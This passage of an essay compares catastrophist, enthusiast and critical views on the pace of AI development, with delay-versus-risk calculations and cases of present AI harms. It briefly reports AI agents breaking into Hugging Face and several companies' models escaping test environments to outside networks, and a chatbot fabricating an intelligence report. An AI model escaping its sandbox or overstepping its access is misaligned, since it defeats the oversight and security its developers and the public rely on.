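Even someone who accepts every premise may doubt that the catastrophists' efforts help. Marcus believes that a decade of their warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that a technology could end the world put in billions more, and that the safety research they have paid for has not produced a working solution to the central problem. It is hard to know how much of the investment the warnings caused, since the products would have attracted plenty of money anyway. But concern about AI did help create some of the companies now racing, including Anthropic.

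Marcus still sees a role for government in AI. A month after Coxon's resignation, he predicted that AI would cost human lives and said that the companies' self-regulation and the White House's safety framework were not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He and Amodei could support many of the same rules even though they disagree completely about extinction.

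Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that a ban on superintelligence might deprive people of the tools they need against pandemics, asteroids and climate change. An AI that can design a virus might also design the vaccine. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a delay of a year or two, because the tools would still arrive, though too late for some of the people who need them. Amodei knows what such a delay can mean, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

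## The enthusiast position: a good future could come faster

Enthusiasts fear that AI will arrive too late for people it could have saved, while catastrophists fear that it will arrive before people are ready for it. The enthusiasts' argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI will greatly reduce disease, poverty and other losses.
2. Each year of delay therefore costs lives and welfare.
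3. The risks are small, or people can best handle them by building more AI.
4. Hastening AI is therefore a duty, and slowing it is a wrong.

### Andreessen's two texts

Andreessen (2023) argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI can add to human intelligence. He argues that intelligent people tend to learn more, earn more and live longer, and that without intelligence we would all still be living in mud huts. He predicts that every child will have an endlessly patient AI tutor, every scientist an AI assistant, and every general an AI adviser that helps to avoid needless bloodshed. He calls developing and spreading AI a "moral obligation".

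Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he applied the same reasoning to people who want to slow AI down. He wrote that any slowdown causes deaths, and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* connects this language with effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that divides people into accelerationists and "decels".

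"Murder" is too strong a word. Blocking an ambulance is worse than failing to call one, but a police officer who stops an ambulance because engineers think the bridge ahead is about to collapse isn't a murderer, even if the patient dies and the bridge turns out to be sound. Whether it is wrong to slow AI depends on how good the reasons are for thinking AI is dangerous, so the conclusion needs the third premise.

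Andreessen defends that premise by saying that AI is mathematics and code, which people own and control. He says it isn't alive, so it has no goals and will no more decide to kill us than a toaster will. He also complains that people who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis and can't say how we would know we were getting into danger. He had a point about testing in 2023, but researchers can now test for specific dangerous behaviour, and they have found some. AI also doesn't have to be alive to do harm, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. In notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen calls AI infinitely compassionate when describing its benefits but only code when discussing its dangers.

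Andreessen expects criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to misuse AI. He thinks only a totalitarian world government could stop them, because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and published papers. He would enforce the existing laws against hacking and bioweapons and use AI for defence. This could work well against hackers, because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses before hackers exploit them. This approach is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to billions of people, while a virus spreads by itself.

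Some enthusiasts also take the risks seriously. *s/acc*, a manifesto for "safe accelerationism", also argues that any delay would be hugely harmful, but warns that reckless acceleration could be self-destructive. It calls for fast progress in small steps, with nobody taking a monopolistic share of the benefits.

### What a year of delay costs

We can weigh the cost of delay against the risk of hurrying. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year earlier would save d lives, that N people are alive, and that hurrying adds x to the probability that AI kills everyone. On average, hurrying then costs x × N lives, so it saves more lives than it costs only if

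x < d / N

If d is 30 million and N is 8 billion, the threshold is 0.375 percent, or about one in 267. Someone should therefore prefer to wait if they think speeding up AI by a year would add one percentage point to the risk of extinction, and to hurry if they think it would add only 0.1 points.

The figure of 30 million is based on AI preventing about half of all deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI prevented all of them, the threshold would be about 0.78 percent.

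This calculation counts lives rather than years of life. Most people who die in a given year are old or ill, while extinction would also kill healthy children. If each person saved gained ten years on average and each person killed by extinction lost forty, the threshold would fall to 0.094 percent. But if AI could reverse ageing, as Bostrom thinks superintelligence could, old people would have as many years to lose as children, and the threshold would return to 0.375 percent.

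If each cure takes ten years to reach patients, getting the AI a year earlier still gets each cure to them a year earlier. This saves as many lives as if cures reached patients immediately, only later. But the threshold falls if something other than AI limits how fast cures arrive. If trials, factories and hospitals slow progress so much that an extra year of AI brings cures forward by only two months, d is 5 million and the threshold is about 0.06 percent.

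Catastrophists want to wait because they expect research to make AI safer. Suppose that AI launched today would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Launching today instead of next year then adds one percentage point of risk, nearly three times the original threshold, so it is better to wait. But each further year removes less risk. After about nine years the risk is down to 3.75 percent, and from then on another year of waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented. If the risk today were only 2 percent, the first year would remove just 0.2 points, and it would be better to launch at once.

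An enthusiast and a catastrophist can therefore agree about the value of a life and the speed of safety research, and disagree about what to do only because one puts the present risk at 2 percent and the other at 10 percent.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support so many people that each second's delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that, if those people count, reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny fraction of that future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, lowering the risk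 of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

By that reckoning, hurrying by a year is worthwhile only if it raises the risk by less than one in a billion. Even if we count just ten future people for everyone now alive, the threshold is 0.034 percent.

| Assumption | Largest added risk that a year's hurry can justify |
|---|---|
| AI saves 30 million lives a year | 0.375 percent |
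| AI prevents every death | 0.78 percent |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, and extinction costs each person 40 | 0.094 percent |
| A year's hurry brings cures forward by two months | 0.06 percent |
| Ten future people count for each living person | 0.034 percent |
| Everyone who could ever live counts | Less than 0.0000001 percent |

Philosophers disagree about whether possible people count morally. Many of us think that we owe a decent world to those who will live in it, but that we wrong nobody by not bringing them into existence. Bostrom argued in 2003 that people who hold this view have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those now alive will die of old age before technology can save them, which gives them a reason to care how soon that technology arrives.

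### Bostrom's later calculation

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes up that second view and considers only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, which others have likened to Russian roulette, to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. His reason is that without superintelligence, all of us will be dead within decades.

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy twenty-year-old's, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If AI could extend life by only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

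These limits are far above 0.375 percent because the alternative is different. The 97 percent applies to a choice between now and never, and hardly anyone has to make that choice. Most people who want to slow AI down want to launch it later, so the relevant question is how long to wait. Let p be the risk of launching today, s the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch. Life expectancy is highest after a wait of

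t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or with an immediate launch if the result is negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the waits for many combinations, including these:

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | 5 percent risk today | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1 percent | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
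| 10 percent | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting gains nothing if safety research makes no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. A long wait makes the most sense when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

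The model overstates the harm of waiting, at least for the next few years. It gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which means an average of 40 more years of life. For 8 billion people, that is about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. If the risk is 20 percent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best wait of eight months. Using the real death rate of about 0.78 percent changes that to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but the best wait would still be much closer to a decade than to eight months.

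The results also depend on how much people value the distant future of their own lives. In the model, people who discount future years by 3 percent a year should never launch an AI that has a 50 percent chance of killing them if research can't lower that risk, but people who don't discount future years should launch it immediately.

Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before its full release, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before anyone has AGI, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Once it exists, they can study the system itself and use it to speed up their work. He expects safety research to progress very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and more slowly afterwards. Amodei uses much the same reasoning when he calls for slowing down now that models misbehave in ways worth studying,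 though he wants companies to start before AI is as capable as Bostrom has in mind.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds Bostrom's paper alarming. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that it replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation of their life expectancy. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

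In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison in favour of acceleration and forget its limits. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's ethical view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. So enthusiasts can't cite the paper as his verdict that AI should come sooner, and they would have to make their own case for leaving out future generations.

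### Who would receive the benefits

The calculation counts every life saved equally. Critics doubt that the benefits would reach most people. In 1996 doctors had drug combinations that kept HIV under control, but most Africans who needed them went without for about another decade.

Andreessen answers that greed will spread the benefits. The owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. Elon Musk, for example, started with an expensive sports car and used the profits to develop cheaper cars. Andreessen says the same is happening with AI, since anyone can use a good chatbot for free. In the manifesto he also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create.

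This argument works well for chatbots, which cost little to provide to one more person, but less well for treatments that need refrigerators, nurses and hospitals. Nordhaus' figure shows that most of the value goes to people other than the innovators, but not which people receive it. As Oldenburg and Papyshev observe, Andreessen assumes that free markets will distribute the gains fairly.

Workers might also lose the income they need to buy even cheap products. Andreessen appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. He concludes that people would still have work even if AI surpassed them at everything. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed. Governments could tax the owners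 of AI and share the money. Andreessen agrees that markets can pay for welfare programmes, but he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

Unequal benefits don't by themselves make delay better. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical views do, strengthens the case for speed, but only if new treatments reach them in time. A poor farmer who would get a treatment twenty years after everyone else bears the same risk of extinction as a billionaire and may well die before it arrives.

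### Whether patients are waiting for better AI

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote among the enthusiasts, thinks AI will make regulatory delay more harmful. He wrote in 2023 that when intelligence is no longer scarce, the remaining constraints matter more, and slow regulators hold back more "cognitive horsepower". If AI produced ten times as many useful drugs, a year's delay in approving them would lead to about ten times as many deaths.

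Cowen's point gives enthusiasts a reason to speed up approvals, but it also weakens their case for speeding up AI. If a regulator can review only fifty drugs a year and companies already submit a hundred, a model that invents another hundred mostly lengthens the queue. The same may be true elsewhere in the economy, since only a quarter of US businesses use existing AI. Even Andreessen blames inequality on housing, education and health care, which he says resist new technology and have too much government intervention, and faster models wouldn't remove those obstacles.

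Better AI could still save lives without faster regulators. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI helped choose better candidates, the same number of trials would produce more approved drugs. But Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients worldwide. Enthusiasts who care most about saving lives should therefore begin with faster trials and wider access to proven treatments. A regulator can withdraw a drug approved too soon, and no such mistake could cause extinction.

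### Whether markets correct irreversible mistakes

Andreessen trusts markets because, according to the manifesto, a seller who fails to attract customers has to change or leave the market. He considers the precautionary principle, under which governments restrict a technology until its makers have shown that it is safe, deeply immoral. He believes it stopped the large-scale use of nuclear power, and that this was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime.

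Nuclear power is a good example of the harm caution can do, because people burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear accidents do. But even the worst nuclear accident leaves engineers and governments able to learn from it. Market correction also depends on customers suffering from a bad product and taking their money elsewhere. It works poorly when the victims never bought anything, or when the damage exceeds what the company owns, because bankruptcy limits the company's losses. It can't work at all after extinction. Andreessen himself believes change happens only "on the margin", in steps small enough to test. That is a reason to trust markets with most technology, but not with a step nobody could reverse.

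Andreessen replies that governments make mistakes too. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he borrows economists' story of the Baptists and the bootleggers during Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and the bootleggers got rich from the ban. He thinks sincere campaigners for AI safety will likewise help big companies obtain rules that keep out competitors. His example is the 2010 banking reform, after which the largest American banks grew even larger. He also thinks some of these campaigners are bootleggers themselves, because they get paid to worry about AI. By that standard we should also be suspicious of Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies.

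Bostrom describes how a pause could go wrong even if everyone behind it were sincere. If it came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Development could move to secret or military projects. Chips could keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and the authority that enforced it could become oppressive. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses its head start to make its system safer, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thought no company was more than a few months ahead, which doesn't leave much time for that work.

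These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and some of them are reasons to start it later. They don't make a bad ban as serious a mistake as one that leads to extinction, which can't be reversed. A government can repeal a ban, though too late for those who died while it was in force.

### Speed for its benefits and speed to beat China

Many people who want AI to advance quickly care less about diseases than about China. Andreessen gives both reasons. In 2023 he wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it worldwide, and that China saw AI as a means of controlling its population. He recommended Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." In June 2025, according to Awesome Capital's *Andreessen 'Cold War' Warn* (2025), he called the contest a "two-horse race" and said it was becoming the equivalent of the Cold War. In 2026 his firm,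 a16z, was still promoting an agenda that treats harmful government policies as the greatest threat to the startups behind American technological leadership.

The US government adopted similar language. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and in July the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

The two reasons for speed support different policies. Someone who wants faster progress because people are dying should welcome a Chinese cure for cancer as much as an American one, and should worry that limits on selling advanced chips to China slow research there. An American who wants to stay ahead of China may support those limits. Andreessen's support for open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, fits the aim of saving lives better than the aim of staying ahead, because Chinese companies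 can download it too.

Rivalry also affects what a delay would achieve. If American companies waited a year and Chinese companies did not, the world would get advanced AI at nearly the same time, perhaps with no less risk. This is a serious objection to a pause by one country. But rivalry can also lead each side to take risks that would be foolish for the world as a whole. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors concerned mainly with their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques might then encourage these actors to launch sooner, so the danger wouldn't always fall.

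Winning the race is also worth much less if the winner can't control what it has built. Someone who wants to beat China therefore has to show both that American companies can build the AI first and that they can control it.

Bostrom suggests that if the two countries are about equally advanced in AI, they might agree to pause large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. If the inspections worked, neither country would gain on the other, so people who want speed only to stay ahead could accept the pause. Anyone who wants faster progress to help the sick would still have to ask whether the pause removed enough risk to justify the deaths that an earlier AI might have prevented.

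## The critical position: the harmful future is already here

Critics think that catastrophists and enthusiasts overlook the people AI is already hurting, as they argue about how soon superintelligence should come.

1. AI already harms people we can identify.
2. These harms continue older discrimination and exploitation.
3. Talk of a coming superintelligence draws attention away from the harms, which suits the companies responsible.
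4. Attention and law should therefore turn to what companies and governments do with AI now.

Gebru, Bender and two colleagues made most of this argument in March 2023, in reply to the letter that called for a pause. Their statement (DAIR, 2023) listed harms the letter had ignored: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic text and images spread prejudice and pollute public information, and a few people gain power over everyone else. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who face automated border controls and artists whose work companies have used. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media.

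### False debts and false matches

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to demand money back from welfare recipients. The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If a woman earned A$26,000 in half a year of work and nothing in the other half, the software counted this as A$1,000 in every fortnight. She then seemed to have hidden income while she was unemployed, and she got a bill unless she could prove otherwise. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people this way. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

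Critics count even formulas as crude as this as AI because they care about which decisions institutions hand over to machines. *The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats "AI" as a marketing term for several kinds of automation, from chatbots to software that helps set bail. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that AI harms people, but some of the evidence then has no bearing on the systems that catastrophists fear.

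Bender and Hanna also describe two wrongful arrests in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because face-recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to a frame from a video of a theft. In February 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours over a car theft, although the woman in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most people known to have been falsely matched in this way.

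The size of the search helps to explain the mistake. The police compared the frame from the theft with 49 million photos. If software wrongly matched only one photo in a million, a search that large would still produce about 49 innocent suspects. In 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to stop its officers arresting people based only on a face match.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it. A federal judge let the case go ahead in May 2025, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle it along with several similar cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies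 causing his death and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Most of them would probably have had such thoughts without a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. But with so many vulnerable users, a small change in how a model responds to despair could cause or prevent many deaths.

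### The people whose work goes into AI

In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter for its models. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, at most 16 percent of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid their employer, the contractor Sama. Sama said the fee also covered its other costs. Some workers described lasting psychological harm.

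Sama also employed people to moderate Facebook posts. A psychiatrist later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of these moderators, and in September 2024 a Kenyan appeal court ruled that moderators could sue Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya.

Writers have had more success. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. One of them, the Irish writer Mark O'Connell, writes in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that his share came to several thousand dollars, which he had not received as of September.

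### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that imitates a real person. Some apps "undress" anyone in a photo, and teenagers have used them to humiliate classmates. According to Bender and Hanna, 99 percent of deepfakes show women.

Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women in photos that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature within weeks, after regulators in several countries had begun to investigate.

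The United States already had a law against this kind of abuse. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including synthetic ones. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

### How much the harms owe to the past

In 2016 the sociologist Ruha Benjamin gave a talk in Princeton called "Are Robots Racist?" As Benjamin (2024) recalls in *The New Artificial Intelligentsia*, a mathematician in the audience agreed that discrimination by algorithms mattered, but assured her that more advanced AI would eventually show people how to solve it. She doubts this, and writes that many of the people behind face recognition, "smart" weapons and software that speeds up factory work also present themselves as humanity's saviours.

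The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports her doubt. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model that counted the lack of Dutch nationality against applicants. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. A more accurate model might have predicted fraud better, but the parents mainly needed officials who would believe them and a court that would hear them.

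Unequal power also affects whose survival people worry about. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North can dwell on minimising future suffering while remaining ignorant of suffering elsewhere. Its example is Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were doing damage before chatbots existed.

We can learn more from history about who suffers from AI than about what AI has changed. Men harassed women long before image generators existed, but a schoolboy could not make a convincing nude picture of a classmate in a few seconds. A lonely teenager in 1990 could not talk to a chatbot at any hour, for as long as he liked. Critics who describe such changes only as a continuation of old injustices may miss new dangers, and catastrophists may make the opposite mistake by ignoring those injustices.

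### What more capable AI would change

Many critics also doubt AI's abilities. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), the journalist Branko Marcetic argues that AI does harm because people are forcing a "flawed, error-ridden technology" into every part of life. He cites a CNN story about an analyst for US special operations who, in the spring of 2026, used a chatbot to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to board the ship. Planes had already taken off when officials discovered the mistake.

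A better chatbot would make this mistake less often, but people check a reliable system less. Suppose analysts receive 1,000 reports from a chatbot that is wrong 10 percent of the time. They check everything and catch 95 of the 100 errors, so five get through. If a better model is wrong 1 percent of the time and the analysts stop checking, ten errors get through.

Some harms occur when AI works as intended. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* points to Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to draw up lists of people to kill. According to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, the army usually bombed these people at home at night, when their families were there, and used other software to learn when they had arrived. As The Nation observes, these systems did what their users wanted, and a more capable version would have found targets faster. The same is true of deepfakes,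 which become more convincing as image generators improve.

Critics can therefore accept everything AI achieved in 2026 and still hold that it harms people and often repeats old injustices. Marcetic doesn't dismiss worries about superintelligence, but he thinks the people debating it overlook existing dangers.

Gebru and Bender's group called superintelligence imaginary in 2023, when the best public model was GPT-4. Richard Seymour still defends a version of that claim in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may say that a model "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, but he thinks they then mistake the want for a real cause that could produce further wants, such as a wish to stay switched on. He may be right about what goes on inside a model, but a model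 can beat people without wanting anything, as the chess program Stockfish does.

Leigh Phillips replied to such arguments the next day in the same magazine, Jacobin. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) points out that the story of the boy who cried wolf doesn't teach that wolves don't exist. Phillips adds that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own models had also escaped from test environments and reached outside networks.

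Critics make a stronger case about these incidents when they blame careless companies than when they deny that the models are capable. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the models a route to the internet. Ball objects to reports that the model had "gone rogue" because they direct attention to the software rather than to the company's poor security. On this account, the break-in is one more present harm, and the remedy is to make companies behave more carefully. A catastrophist could agree and add that the next company to make such a mistake may have a much more capable model.

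A sceptic may also want to restrain the companies without being a critic in the full sense. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport does not object to AI research itself, but he wants the government to intervene because he thinks the leading laboratories' belief in superintelligence makes them incapable of reform.

To argue that attention to superintelligence is wasted, critics have to show that this attention comes at the expense of people AI is harming now. Calling superintelligence a fantasy isn't enough if it might be possible.

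### Whether fear of extinction makes the public care less

Critics disagree about whether anyone intends the distraction. Bender and Hanna call talk of "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity, a "ruse" that distracts people from daily harms. Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who thinks such warnings can create a smokescreen whether or not anyone means them to.

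The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how existential risk narratives affect public opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

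Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductory texts, all about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, all about its immediate dangers or all about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

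The table shows the difference in ratings between people who had read about existential risk and people who had read nothing. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because anyone who tests dozens of hypotheses will find some differences by chance.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
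|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
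| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. They fell only in the second experiment, where participants thought immediate harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's unadjusted p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 points looks unlikely. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI was also more capable of causing immediate harm.

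In the third experiment, all four groups also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They thought the two kinds of harm would matter about equally if they happened, which is odd because existential harms could include the end of humanity.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction, but their method could have missed how people choose between risks when their time is limited. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry about all of them at once, but someone with ten minutes to write to a politician has to choose a subject. Five headlines may also affect people less than years of news coverage. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention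 to present problems.

A later message test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose. The researchers wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages chosen at random, from which the person picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages, which let the researchers work out how compelling the messages were relative to one another.

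Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction" even after the famous warnings of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of teenage suicides spread in August 2025.

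They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand rules against it. But they recommend talking about jobs and children, because those subjects are more likely to move people. If they are right, concern about present harms may do more to help the catastrophists' cause than talk of extinction does to hurt the critics' cause.

Both studies predate Coxon's resignation. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, described the subject as one that people had dropped. By September it was widely covered in the news, and The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64 percent of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Americans were already pessimistic about AI in other ways before the summer. In a Pew poll cited in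 Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), 16 percent expected AI to be good for society and 40 percent expected it to be bad. Nobody has yet shown that people worried less about their jobs in September because they worried more about extinction.

### Whether it changes what governments do

Neither the experiments nor the message test measured what governments do or where money goes. Stilgoe worries mainly about what governments do. He tells *Prospect* that if we build regulation around a fantasy about the future, we "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

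There is some evidence that fear of extinction has influenced policy. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. It also mentions SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to test them for catastrophic dangers. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

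Bareis and colleagues' most striking example is much less convincing. They say Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, and the ties between JD Vance, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen and Vance have both opposed slowing AI down for the sake of safety.

A British decision gives critics better evidence. The government founded its best-known AI body, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023, amid alarm about the most powerful models. When it renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gave national security as the reason, including threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so it is hard to say how much fear of extinction influenced the decision.

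The history of the European Union's AI Act suggests that concern about future catastrophes need not displace action on present harms. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, dealt with uses such as hiring, credit, policing and welfare. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added rules for the most powerful general models, including duties to assess large-scale risks, but they kept the rules on discrimination and lengthened the list of banned practices. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and by the end of 2025 nearly every state had a law against some kind of deepfake. Only California and New York had passed laws aimed mainly at catastrophes from the most advanced models. Some of the laws on present harms may be weak, but legislators clearly had time to pass them.

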